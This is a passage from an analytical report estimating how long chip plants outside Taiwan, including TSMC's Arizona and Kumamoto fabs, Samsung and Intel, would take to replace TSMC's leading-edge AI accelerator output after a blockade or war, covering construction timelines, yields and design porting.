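# How quickly chip plants outside Taiwan could replace TSMC's leading-edge AI chip output

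## What Taiwan supplies and how long analysts say it would take to replace

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its factories, called fabs, make most of the processors that train and run advanced AI models. Nearly all of those fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Officials, analysts and AI forecasters have therefore asked how long the rest of the world would need to restore the supply if a war or blockade stopped it. Published estimates range from 20 months to several decades, in good part because people were answering different questions.

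### One accelerator, from design to server

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia, for example, designs accelerators but owns no fabs, so it sends its designs to TSMC, which prints them layer by layer on silicon wafers using one of its newest process generations, or nodes. Node names like N4 and N3 are labels and don't measure anything on the chip. For the finest layers, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. TSMC then cuts the wafer into dies, which are individual pieces of patterned silicon.

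TSMC makes Nvidia's largest dies in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. These dies measure close to 800 square millimetres, about the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one, so yield, the share of dies that work, is harder to keep high on an accelerator than on a phone chip of around 100 square millimetres.

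To become an accelerator, a working die needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it, and most of that memory comes from South Korea. TSMC joins the processor and memory into one unit in Taiwan using CoWoS, the best-known form of advanced packaging. Other manufacturers then mount the finished units in servers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes Taiwan as central to server manufacturing too, so the island is involved in three stages of the chain: die fabrication, packaging and server manufacturing.

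In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to TSMC's new plant in Phoenix to celebrate the first Nvidia AI chip made in the United States. Huang didn't mention that the chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, Mickle reported in the New York Times in February 2026 (*The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*). Continuum Economics, a forecasting firm, describes the same return trip for the Arizona plant's chips generally. An American fab that depends on Taiwanese packaging would supply no finished accelerators the day after a blockade began.

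### What the percentages count

Anyone who reads about Taiwan's chips soon meets a percentage, usually 90 or higher. The published figures count different things:

- **Above 90%** is Taiwan's share of the world's advanced-node capacity, meaning the wafers that fabs could process at the newest nodes, in the December 2025 analysis by Patel and colleagues. They put its share of all semiconductor output, old nodes included, above 60%.
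- **92%** is TSMC's share of logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at ten nanometres or below, as given by Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a study from the RAND Corporation. They took it from an April 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, so the number is older than any accelerator now on sale.
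- **97%** is what the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Mickle judged it slightly above industry estimates and used 90%.
- **62%** is Taiwan's share of "the world's most advanced logic semiconductors" in Insurance Journal (2026), which also gives TSMC 70% of global foundry revenue. The revenue figure covers mature chips and TSMC's plants abroad, and leaves out chips that Intel makes for itself.
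- **45%** is the share of their advanced semiconductors that big American technology firms get from Taiwan, in trade data quoted by Continuum Economics. It counts direct shipments only, and so misses a Taiwanese chip that arrives inside a server from a third country.

In 2025, 74% of TSMC's own wafer revenue came from nodes at seven nanometres and below, a figure that is easy to misread as a world share.

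Plants elsewhere would have to grow tenfold to replace Taiwan's leading-edge capacity if its share is 90%, but only about 2.6-fold if it is 62%. The 62% figure is probably lower largely because it uses a looser definition of "most advanced" that includes Intel's processors for its own products. The 90% figure is the better guide for accelerators, because they are made on TSMC's newest lines and Intel's capacity for its own chips has so far contributed little to their production.

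There is no equally careful count for accelerators specifically. Mickle reports only that TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. Taiwan's share of finished accelerators is probably higher than its share of wafers, since even the dies made in Arizona go back to Taiwan for packaging.

### What would count as recovery

"Replacing Taiwan" can mean reaching any of three finish lines, and years may separate them.

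The nearest milestone is the first accelerator made wholly outside Taiwan, including its wafer, packaging and memory. A few thousand units would be enough to meet it, because it requires only that a working supply chain exists. The second milestone is the pre-disruption level, the rate of output just before supply stopped. The furthest is the trend level, the output the world would have reached by that date without the disruption.

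The trend level, meaning the output expected without a disruption, keeps rising while replacement plants are being built. If accelerator output had been growing by 50% a year, trend output would be 3.4 times the old level after three years, so a recovery that had just regained the old level would be at 30% of trend. If the same recovery took five years, it would be at 13%. The gap would then close only if the new plants expanded faster than the old industry had been expanding. An AI company planning its next data centre cares mostly about the trend level, while a government worried about a total stop may settle for regaining the old level. Few published estimates specify which level they use.

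The way Taiwan's supply is lost also matters. Continuum Economics distinguishes between a quarantine by China's coast guard, which might be partial and temporary, a formal sea and air blockade by its armed forces, and an invasion. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg forecast that world output would fall by 5% in a blockade and nearly 10% in a war between the United States and China.

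A blockade would leave the fabs, machines and staff in place. If it ended on terms that let trade resume, recovery would mean restarting plants, and customers would mainly need to know whether their chip stocks would last until then. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Semiconductor Industry Association hired the consulting firm McKinsey to work out what would happen if companies could get no chips from Taiwan. In a confidential report that Mickle reviewed, McKinsey found that many of the biggest American technology companies held enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses broke down.

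In the same year, ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a newsletter post with an interview, quoted the US commerce secretary's figure of five days of chip inventory at American companies. McKinsey's longer figure can also be right, because the five days described companies in the middle of a shortage, while McKinsey's finding described many of the largest technology firms. Neither figure is about accelerators. Companies short of computing power tend to install accelerators as they arrive, so they probably hold smaller inventories of them. Accelerators already in data centres would keep running during a three-month blockade, so it would delay expansion without reducing existing capacity.

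Permanent loss is a different problem, which covers both the destruction of the plants and a Chinese takeover after which they no longer serve foreign customers. Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, doubted in the ChinaTalk interview that ASML would keep sending engineers to service machines in an occupied Taiwan. Losing TSMC's own staff is the larger worry. 87% of its roughly 83,000 employees work in Taiwan, by Patel and colleagues' count, and 88% of its managers are Taiwanese. Recovering from a war that destroyed the plants would be much easier if several thousand engineers could leave than if they were trapped, and hardly any analysts state which case they assume.

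### The short estimate

The lowest published estimate of how long other firms would take to catch up to TSMC is 20 months. It appears in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong forum post that gives Xi Jinping's age as 72, which dates it to between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The post attributes the estimate to "this report" without giving the report's title or assumptions. It describes its own thoughts on the subject as mostly speculation and asks for proper modelling.

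Catching up to TSMC most naturally means matching its technology, which a rival could do on a single production line while still far from TSMC's volume. Construction times also support reading the 20-month figure this way. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a sample of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020 that took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. To restore Taiwan's output with new plants in 20 months (1.7 years), builders would have to start almost everywhere in the first weeks, work at the pace of the fastest region, and reach good yields immediately. The figure is therefore at best an estimate for matching TSMC's technology, or for rivals that already have fabs. It deserves little weight until someone sets out its assumptions.

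### Estimates of a few years

A 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association is the usual source for the estimate that replacing all of Taiwan's foundry capacity after a permanent loss would take a minimum of three years and about $350 billion. That capacity includes the older nodes that supply cars and appliances, so the estimate covers far more than AI chips.

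Martin and colleagues at RAND, who finished their research in August 2022, give a similar range of two to five years for America and its allies to build and equip enough fabs to replace Taiwan's lost output. They call their assumptions about tooling, permits and the labour market optimistic. The range accompanies a tabletop exercise in which officials and industry representatives responded to a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan. The exercise did not simulate building fabs, and the players underestimated the time, the cost and the difficulty of finding staff. The range is best read as expert judgement about how long construction would take to restore output to its level before the disruption.

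A third figure in this range comes from AI forecasting. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) treats an invasion of Taiwan as one of the events that could hold AI back, and expects production to shift over some years to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad. A critic objected that Samsung was only about one generation behind and had recently made Nvidia's GPUs. One of the paper's authors replied that losing TSMC would probably delay advanced AI by "a handful of years", and listed the steps needed to recover. Nvidia would have to bid for capacity at Samsung, and Samsung would have to work out which existing contracts it could get out of. Engineers from both companies would rework the chip for Samsung's process (a design port), make new masks, the stencils that carry the pattern, and fix early yield problems. Finally, someone would have to build new fabs for the many orders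 from TSMC's other customers before Nvidia could return to its old volumes.

This is also judgement, but it is itemised, so a reader can dispute one step and keep the rest. The bidding step is now dated, because the author doubted in 2023 that Nvidia could outbid Apple, and Nvidia has since become the world's most valuable company. The author's point that investors might hesitate to pay for new fabs while nobody knew whether the conflict would spread or subside holds up better. A blockade with no clear end could slow rebuilding more than destruction would, at least in the first year.

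The paper also describes the chip shortage that hit carmakers after 2020, which supports the view that replacing Taiwan's output would take years. Chipmakers took around three years to catch up with demand, even though carmakers bought only about a tenth of the world's semiconductors, mostly needed older nodes, and stood to lose some $210 billion of revenue in 2021 alone. The loss of Taiwan would cause a far larger shortage, which could take longer to resolve. However, wartime powers and funding, which were absent in the earlier shortage, could speed up the recovery.

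### Estimates of 15 years and more

ChinaTalk's post, published in 2022, the same year the RAND team finished its work, gives a very different number. Its author wrote that if war or embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, world production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years" and replacement would cost trillions of dollars. The post gives no calculation for either figure. It covers all chips and predates volume production at TSMC's Arizona fab.

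The interview that follows the 15-year claim gives better reasons for it than the claim itself does. Breckenfeld thought that new fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea would take a few years, which is close to RAND's view, and called even that optimistic. The extra decade is for what happens after the fabs are built. They might not reach TSMC's yields, and without its engineers the operators would have to relearn methods that TSMC keeps secret. Breckenfeld described retraining such a workforce as the effort of a generation. The other guest, Hassan Khan, who holds a doctorate in engineering and public policy, expected some staff of TSMC's suppliers to leave Taiwan and take their expertise to fabs elsewhere, though with a lag. If the engineers were not lost, most of the gap between 15 years and RAND's five would disappear.

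Patel and colleagues go further, writing that "restoring advanced logic capabilities from zero would take decades." They make the claim in passing, while arguing for bringing production onshore, and show no model for it. Without Taiwan, the world would still have advanced fabs run by Samsung and Intel, as well as TSMC's own in Arizona, as the same analysis describes at length. "Decades" may well be right for how long humanity would take to reinvent leading-edge chipmaking, but it is little help in estimating how long the existing plants abroad would take to expand.

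The most recent estimate has the same weakness. In April 2026 Chatham House wrote that building alternative sources of semiconductor supply "will take decades" and vast political and financial capital, both of which Europe lacks. It was discussing peacetime contingency planning on European budgets, not an emergency. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the United States to rely on Taiwan "for decades", but that forecast assumes Taiwan's plants keep running and doesn't estimate how long it would take to replace them. A Taiwanese researcher quoted by Tom's Hardware warned that one well-placed missile could mean no new iPhone for three years, but that judgement is about phones rather than AI chips.

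### Where the estimates really disagree

No one in this debate has published a model of how accelerator output would recover. The closest is an economic model of competition between foundries in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024). Miao fitted it to the industry's record of technology upgrades and found that firms advance one step at a time, leapfrogging is rare, and companies that drop out seldom return. Followers' unit cost for research is about 22% of the leader's, but they stay behind, in part because prices for a new node fall soon after its introduction and latecomers earn too little to fund the next step.

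That record favours the longer estimates, but the reason behind it suggests that replacement could go faster if TSMC's Taiwanese output vanished. Prices would soar, Samsung and Intel would become the leaders, and the main obstacle to their investing enough to catch up would be gone. Past data cannot show how much faster they could then move, because the industry has never lost its leader.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about which chips would get priority. In early 2023, the AGI forecasting paper estimated that Nvidia's GPUs used only about 0.5% of the world's leading-edge wafers. At that share, plants outside Taiwan could in principle have made every AI chip the world was buying by making fewer chips for phones and laptops. AI's share has risen steeply since, so giving AI chips priority would help less now. It is still a reason to expect the supply of AI accelerators to recover sooner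 than Taiwan's output as a whole, which is what the Boston Consulting Group and RAND figures measure.

Three points remain in dispute once estimates that answer a different question are excluded. The first is how fast TSMC's methods can take hold abroad, especially with little help from engineers in Taiwan. The case for 15 years assumes this would be slow. The second is whether Samsung, Intel or Rapidus, a young Japanese foundry, could take over designs drawn for TSMC's nodes and make them in quantity. The third is whether advanced packaging and HBM would delay finished accelerators even after the wafers were available. The estimates in years mostly leave this out because they count fabs.

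## How long a new leading-edge fab takes: TSMC in Arizona and Kumamoto

TSMC has been moving its methods abroad since 2020, in peacetime and with headquarters' support. The record so far suggests that a new leading-edge fab takes three to five years from the start of construction to large-scale output, and much less if the building already exists. These projects had a lot of help from Taiwan, and it is much harder to estimate how long they would take without it.

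### From permits to full output

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, meaning to raise output to the planned level. Wei was answering a question about competitors and had some interest in making the business sound hard, but TSMC's dates in Arizona fit this timeline.

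A new fab first needs permits. Patel and colleagues estimate that American permitting takes about twice as long as Taiwan's, where the authorities must decide some applications within a fixed time. Contractors then lay the foundation and put up the steel frame and outer walls. They raised the last beam at TSMC's second Arizona fab in February 2024, at least 14 months after work began. Next, contractors fit out the cleanroom, where filters keep dust off the wafers, and run the pipes and cables for gases, chemicals and power. The last construction job is to connect the chipmaking machines.

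Once the building is finished, engineers still have to run trial wafers and adjust the machines until the line makes working chips consistently. Each customer also has to qualify its designs, which means checking that chips from the new line perform as they should. The company then raises yield and processes more wafers. These stages overlap and can take a long time. Arizona's first fab reached volume production in late 2024, but Nvidia celebrated its first AI chip there only in October 2025. The fab was still ramping up in July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

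The broadest data for comparing Taiwan's build times are still those in the *GATE* sample, which average roughly two years. Many of those fabs were far simpler than today's leading-edge plants, and the times run only to first production, excluding the ramp-up to full output.

In October 2026, TSMC said it would build another 3 nm fab in Tainan and start production in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). That is 15 to 20 months from announcement to production, less than Wei's minimum for construction alone, so TSMC had probably done some of the preparation already. It also has experienced 3 nm staff and working 3 nm lines nearby. As a rough comparison, the 3 nm fab in Arizona will have taken more than four and a half years, though much of that was waiting.

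### What happened in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020. When the first machines arrived in December 2022, TSMC (2022) promised N4 chips in 2024 and 3 nm chips from a second fab in 2026. By February 2024 the first fab's date had moved to the first half of 2025, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024), a notice from the region's economic development council. TSMC ended up meeting the original 2024 date.

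The second fab slipped to 2028. In January 2026, TSMC brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers were pressing for chips (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). According to 张's account of the October earnings call, *台积电法说会*, Wei narrowed the target to the third quarter of 2027, and machines were already being installed.

The dates for the later fabs come from three reports. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025) covers the third fab's groundbreaking. Chen gives the schedule for that fab's machines and the status of the fourth fab. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) covers the newest site and TSMC's published targets.

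| Arizona fab | Node | Construction began | First machines | Volume production as promised | Actual or current date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | 2021 | December 2022 | 2024, then first half of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second | N3 | By December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 2026, then 2028, then second half of 2027 | Due third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16, a later member of the N2 family | April 2025 | Due September 2027 | By the end of the decade | Unchanged |
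| Fourth | – | Site preparation by July 2026 | – | – | – |
| Fifth | – | 4 December 2026 | – | – | No date announced |

The first Arizona fab took more than three years from the start of construction to volume production, about two of them after the first machines arrived. The second will have taken longer, from 2022 to 2027, but that isn't a good measure of how long such a plant needs. Contractors finished its structure in 2025, and the machines began arriving only around a year later. For much of that time TSMC was planning for 2028, and it sped up when customers asked. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the Arizona schedule depends mostly on the market and on customers' demand.

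The time from the first machines to volume production is a better sign of learning. TSMC now plans for this to take under a year at the second fab, at most half the time it took at the first, but it has missed targets for this building before.

The third fab is the clearest guide to construction time because TSMC started it on a working site when demand was strong. The schedule allows 29 months from groundbreaking to the first machines. If engineers then match the pace planned for the second fab, volume production would start around the middle of 2028, a little over three years after groundbreaking. At the first fab's pace, it would start in September 2029, nearly four and a half years after groundbreaking.

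### Could an emergency make it faster?

Governments and customers would cut some of this time if they were desperate. The most obvious saving is the year or so that the second fab's building stood without machines. Faster permits would also save time. TSMC had planned to break ground on the third fab later in 2025, but it held talks with the US government about faster approvals and started in April, once it had an air permit. Later fabs also share roads, utilities and other infrastructure with the earlier ones, although each still needs its own building and utility plant.

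Even in an emergency, though, officials could not waive the one to two years Wei gives for ramping, because that time is spent learning to run a particular line. Waiving permits would save no time at the first three Arizona fabs, which are already running or under construction.

The supply of ASML's EUV machines is a harder limit. In July 2026 TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he saw no bottleneck to the company's expansion because it plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance. In October he called equipment supply tight, but was still confident for the same reason. Planning ahead helps with expected growth, but nobody can order machines years ahead for a disaster they don't expect. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028, so ASML may need a couple of years to raise output much, even if it wants to.

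TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, against five or six abroad. If Taiwan were lost, ASML could send the EUV machines meant for those 13 plants to Arizona, Japan, Samsung or Intel instead, so fabs abroad might get new machines faster than they do now. They would still lack the machines in Taiwan's existing fabs, which TSMC accumulated over many years. EUV supply therefore seems to give little reason to expect the first few replacement fabs to be late, but it does give strong reason to doubt that anyone could replace all of Taiwan's capacity in one wave of construction.

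Suppliers and people are the other constraint. Cliff Hou, one of TSMC's two chief operating officers, has described its Taiwanese system as a "one-hour" ecosystem in which the company can get anything it needs within an hour. Patel and colleagues found from industry association data that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have not set up in Arizona. The fab there still relies largely on supplies and engineering from Asia. TSMC makes its process gases in-house in Taiwan but buys them from Linde in Phoenix, and they report that an outage at Linde sent impure gas into the fab, forcing TSMC to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, although the accident may not explain the whole drop.

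TSMC tenders each construction job separately and coordinates the work itself instead of hiring one general contractor. This is quick if the contractors know the routine. For Phoenix it brought in three long-standing Taiwanese partners alongside two American firms. The number of Taiwanese engineers who can start up a foreign fab is also limited, and Patel and colleagues thought a rumoured plant in the United Arab Emirates might have slowed Arizona for that reason. A crash programme to build five or six fabs at once would run into the same shortage.

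### The four-point yield lead

In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, then head of TSMC Arizona, said that early yield in Phoenix was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. This suggests that TSMC's methods work well abroad, but the evidence is weaker than it appears, for two reasons that Patel and colleagues give.

TSMC had been making 4 nm chips in volume in Taiwan for more than two years before production started in Arizona. Engineers in Taiwan had already found and fixed most of the early problems, so the Arizona fab received a finished process. Its early products were also easy to make, mostly AMD and Apple dies about an eighth the size of the Nvidia dies that TSMC was making in Tainan.

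Yield depends heavily on die size. In the simplest model, defects land at random and the share of dies without any is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. If D is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the same line yields 90% on dies of 100 square millimetres (1 square centimetre) and 45% on dies of 800 square millimetres. A Taiwanese fab that made the larger dies on one wafer in eleven and the smaller dies on the rest would have an average yield about four points below that of a fab making only the smaller dies, even if both fabs worked equally well.

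If Cassidy was comparing identical chips, die size doesn't explain Arizona's lead in yield and the lead was real, though the maturity of the process would still matter. Either way, Arizona is good evidence that TSMC can copy a well-understood node abroad within a few years while its Taiwanese engineers are available. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* makes the more modest claim that yields are "comparable" to Taiwan's, which is probably safer to use.

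### How much Arizona makes, and how much it might

TSMC's only public figure for the Phoenix campus is "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. The closest to a firm number comes from the 2022 plan, under which the first two fabs would together make over 600,000 wafers a year when complete, or about 50,000 a month. The second fab isn't producing yet, so current output must be well below that.

Apple's orders allow a rough check on the Arizona fab's output. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026. If each chip measures 100 square millimetres, a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 640, of which perhaps 580 would work, so Apple would need around 14,000 wafers a month. It would need fewer if many of the chips are small ones for watches, but other customers' wafers add to the total. Output in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month seems about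 right.

More than 90% of TSMC's total capacity, including older nodes, is in Taiwan. Its first 3 nm fab abroad won't start until 2027, and all its 2 nm production is in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, so if production in Taiwan stopped today, TSMC would have no volume production at either node. Those two nodes brought in 41% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Forecasts of Arizona's future share seem to conflict:

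- City of Phoenix expects around 30% once TSMC completes its announced fabs. The denominator is TSMC's own capacity at 2 nm and more advanced nodes, and there is no completion date.
- Lien Hsien-ming, who heads the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taiwan, expects less than 15% by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026). The denominator is TSMC's worldwide output of advanced chips, and the share covers everything TSMC makes in the United States.

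Lien's forecast and the 30% could easily both be right. Lien forecasts only to 2029 and assumes the third fab won't reach mass production by then, while the 30% is for a campus that might not be finished until well into the 2030s. Lien spoke in January 2026, before TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, but a fab announced in July 2026 would hardly change output by 2029. The third fab could change it, because its machines are due in September 2027 and, at the pace planned for the second fab, it would reach mass production by 2029, contrary to Lien's assumption.

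If Taiwan's production stopped when Arizona had 15% of TSMC's advanced output, Arizona would have to grow its output almost sevenfold to restore the total. At 30%, it would have to grow a little more than threefold. The 30% figure excludes N3 and N4, so it is little help in estimating Arizona's share of accelerators designed for those nodes.

### Kumamoto adds little before 2029

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, started mass production at the end of 2024. It makes older kinds of chip for image sensors and cars, with Sony as the main customer, and it can't make AI accelerators. In October 2026 the Japanese government approved a new plan for the fab to drop 12 to 16 nm chips and make 45,000 wafers a month at 22 to 28 nm, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026).

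The second fab matters more because TSMC switched it to 3 nm in February 2026 to meet demand for AI. TSMC had first planned it for chips of 6 to 12 nm, with some at 40 nm. Japan approved the change. TSMC promises volume production in 2028, but Newtalk reports that it will start in December, so customers probably won't get many chips before 2029. Construction had begun by January 2026, so the fab would take about three years from construction to first production, similar to the best case for Arizona's third fab.

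The switch also cut the plant's capacity from the 48,000 wafers a month originally planned to 6,000 in the approved first stage. TSMC intends to expand later if Japan provides more subsidy. The first stage would supply about an eighth of what TSMC planned in 2022 for its first two Arizona fabs. In a crisis, Kumamoto would be valuable mostly for its staff, who would be a second group outside Taiwan able to run a 3 nm line.

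### If Taiwan were out of reach

TSMC has never had to run a foreign fab without headquarters, so the evidence on whether it could is indirect. The company says it wants Arizona to become an "independent" cluster, and it plans a research centre there. TSMC employs just over 3,500 people in Phoenix, about 4% of its workforce.

TSMC had trouble with an earlier American fab, WaferTech, which it set up in Camas, Washington, in 1996 with three of its customers. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, expected costs close to Taiwan's and later called that "extremely naive". Nearly every cost ran over, and the American managers and headquarters worked badly together. TSMC sent Steve Tso, one of its senior executives, to fix the plant, and it took four years for operations to become normal. Most of the trouble was about money and management, which would matter less if the world were desperate for chips, but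 the plant needed help from Taiwan to recover.

TSMC also keeps its newest work in Taiwan. Wei told analysts in April 2026 that the company reserves land there to ramp up each new node quickly, because production has to be tightly integrated with research and development. Foreign fabs get a process after engineers in Taiwan have worked out the problems.

A cut-off would therefore affect each Arizona fab differently. The first has run N4 for two years and could probably keep making its current products while its materials and spare parts lasted. Its staff would be slower to solve unfamiliar faults, and yields might gradually fall. The second would be worse off if the cut-off came now, because its machines are half installed and there is no volume production of N3 outside Taiwan to learn from. It might still start production, perhaps a year or two late, if enough experienced engineers were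 already in Phoenix. The third would have a building but no machines, and would need a 2 nm process that TSMC has run in volume only in Taiwan.

Beyond that, progress to new nodes would slow sharply. Wei estimates that developing a node such as A14, the successor to N2, building capacity for it and ramping it up takes five to seven years, even with TSMC's research staff in place. The slowdown matters mainly for returning to the trend level, because part of the growth in computing power that AI companies expect comes from better nodes. It matters less for restoring AI chip output, since customers short of accelerators would take more N4 and N3 chips.

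A cut-off in 2030 would be a much smaller problem for these fabs than one next spring, even though the world would rely on far more chips from Taiwan by then. If TSMC keeps to its schedule, Phoenix will have a working 3 nm line by the end of 2027, along with people who have started one up. Each further year of normal operation will leave more of TSMC's knowledge outside Taiwan.

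## Whether Samsung, Intel and Rapidus could take over the work

TSMC's own plants abroad couldn't replace its Taiwanese output for years, so a faster recovery would depend on other companies that already run leading-edge lines. Samsung and Intel both make 2 nm-class chips in volume. Either could probably make usable AI accelerators within about two years of the loss of Taiwan's output. They are less likely to be able to make them in large numbers, because neither has publicly shown good yields on very large dies, and Intel needs nearly all of its output for its own processors.

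### Moving a design to another foundry

Nvidia would have to redo the layout of a chip designed for TSMC's N4 before Samsung could make it. Engineers first describe what a chip should compute, and that description can move to another foundry almost unchanged. They then turn it into a layout of billions of transistors and wires, which only works on one node. Each foundry has its own design rules, such as the minimum spacing between wires. The foundry and its partners also supply libraries of ready-made circuits, from simple logic to on-chip memory and the fast connections to HBM.

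To port the chip, engineers replace those circuits, place and wire everything again, and check that the chip still reaches its target speed within its power limit. If the new foundry lacks a circuit the chip needs, somebody has to design and test one first. Intel is still doing this groundwork for 14A, its next node. In July 2026, its chief executive and finance chief said that Intel was building and validating the circuit library and that a near-final design kit was due in October (Tan and Zinsner, 2026, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*).

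Designers then hand the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry makes masks and runs trial wafers, which usually takes several months at the leading edge. The customer tests the samples, and if it finds a fault, part of the cycle starts again.

Tesla's AI5, a chip for self-driving systems, is the best recent example of a design being adapted for both Samsung and TSMC. In April 2026 Elon Musk said the two companies would make slightly different versions because "they translate designs to physical form differently" (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). Samsung then adapted the design to its process, and one of its engineers announced the tape-out in July. TSMC's version had taped out several months earlier (Shilov, 2026, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*).

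The figure of a few months is for a chip Tesla was already designing for both foundries. Its next chip, AI6, is taking much longer. Tesla signed the contract with Samsung in July 2025, and volume production has slipped to around late 2027, partly because of a delayed trial run on Samsung's 2 nm line, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. That period of more than two years includes designing a new chip and equipping a new fab, so it overstates the time for a port. An unprepared port of an existing accelerator would probably take one to two years to reach volume production. Better design software might shorten the layout work, but it wouldn't reduce the time the fab needs to produce trial wafers.

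### A good yield on phone chips can be a terrible one on accelerators

In the simple random-defect model used for Arizona's yields, the yield of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator die equals the eighth power of the yield of a 100-square-millimetre phone chip.

A production line with 0.6 defects per square centimetre would get a 55% yield on the phone chip, and the manufacturer could sell the working chips, although perhaps at a loss. On the accelerator, the yield would be 0.8%. A standard wafer has room for about 65 accelerator dies, so the manufacturer would process about two wafers, on average, to get one good die.

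| Yield on a 100 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Yield on an 800 mm² die | Working 800 mm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.60 | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 1.7% | 1.1 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 5.8% | 3.7 |
| 85% | 0.16 | 27% | 18 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 43% | 28 |

Actual yields on large dies would be better than this. Defects tend to cluster, which spares some dies, and accelerator designers include spare cores so that they can sell a die with a few switched off. Even so, an improvement that raised yields on small dies from 70% to 85% would multiply the supply of large dies almost fivefold.

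In an emergency, it might be better to replace the large die with several smaller ones. If the yield on the phone chip were 70%, a die of 200 square millimetres would yield 49%, and a wafer would give about 150 good dies. Four of these have the area of one large die, so the wafer would supply silicon for 37 accelerators instead of about four. But engineers would have to redesign the accelerator, the links between the dies would use extra area and power, and each unit would need more advanced packaging.

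### Samsung

Samsung began mass-producing 2 nm chips in South Korea in 2025, but its foundry business earns only about an eleventh of TSMC's revenue. Tom's Hardware attributes the gap mainly to yield, and in August 2026 it reported that Samsung's 2 nm yield was near 55%. A month earlier, Nam had said the market assumed a yield above 60%. Neither figure came from Samsung or included a die size. If they refer to smaller phone chips, Samsung is a long way from making full-size accelerator dies economically.

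Construction of Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, stalled through 2024 and into 2025, reportedly because Samsung had no committed customers and the node planned for the fab had yield problems. The AI6 contract, worth $16.5 billion and running to 2033, gave the fab a customer, and Samsung began installing equipment in April 2026. As of August, it planned trial production by the end of the year, full mass production in 2027 and eventually about 50,000 wafers a month, roughly what TSMC planned in 2022 for its first two Arizona fabs together. *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in September that Taylor had already started production, although this probably means early wafers rather than volume production.

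Tesla has first claim on the plant. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, says that Tesla's AI5 deliveries and possible 2 nm orders from Broadcom, which designs AI chips with other companies, both depend on how well Taylor ramps up. Nam mentions reports that Anthropic might have its own AI chips made at Samsung. These are prospects, but they matter because any accelerator that Samsung qualifies before a crisis would not have to be ported during one.

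Samsung would also have to decide how to divide its cleanroom space between AI processors and memory. It is reviving construction of a fifth fab at Pyeongtaek, its largest site, because of demand for AI memory. Few other companies could make either product.

### Intel

Intel has the most useful spare space. Its 18A node, which is in the 2 nm class, runs in Fab 52 in Arizona and at a site in Oregon. *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) cites a July 2026 report that put output at up to 15,000 wafers a month at each site. Fab 52 could produce much more. *Intel Fab 52 Reportedly Rivals TSMC Arizona Phase 1 and 2* (TrendForce, 2025) describes its capacity as comparable to that of TSMC's first two Arizona fabs combined, and *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported in June that part of Fab 52 stood idle. A neighbouring building, Fab 62, should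 be ready around 2028, and Intel hasn't assigned it a node.

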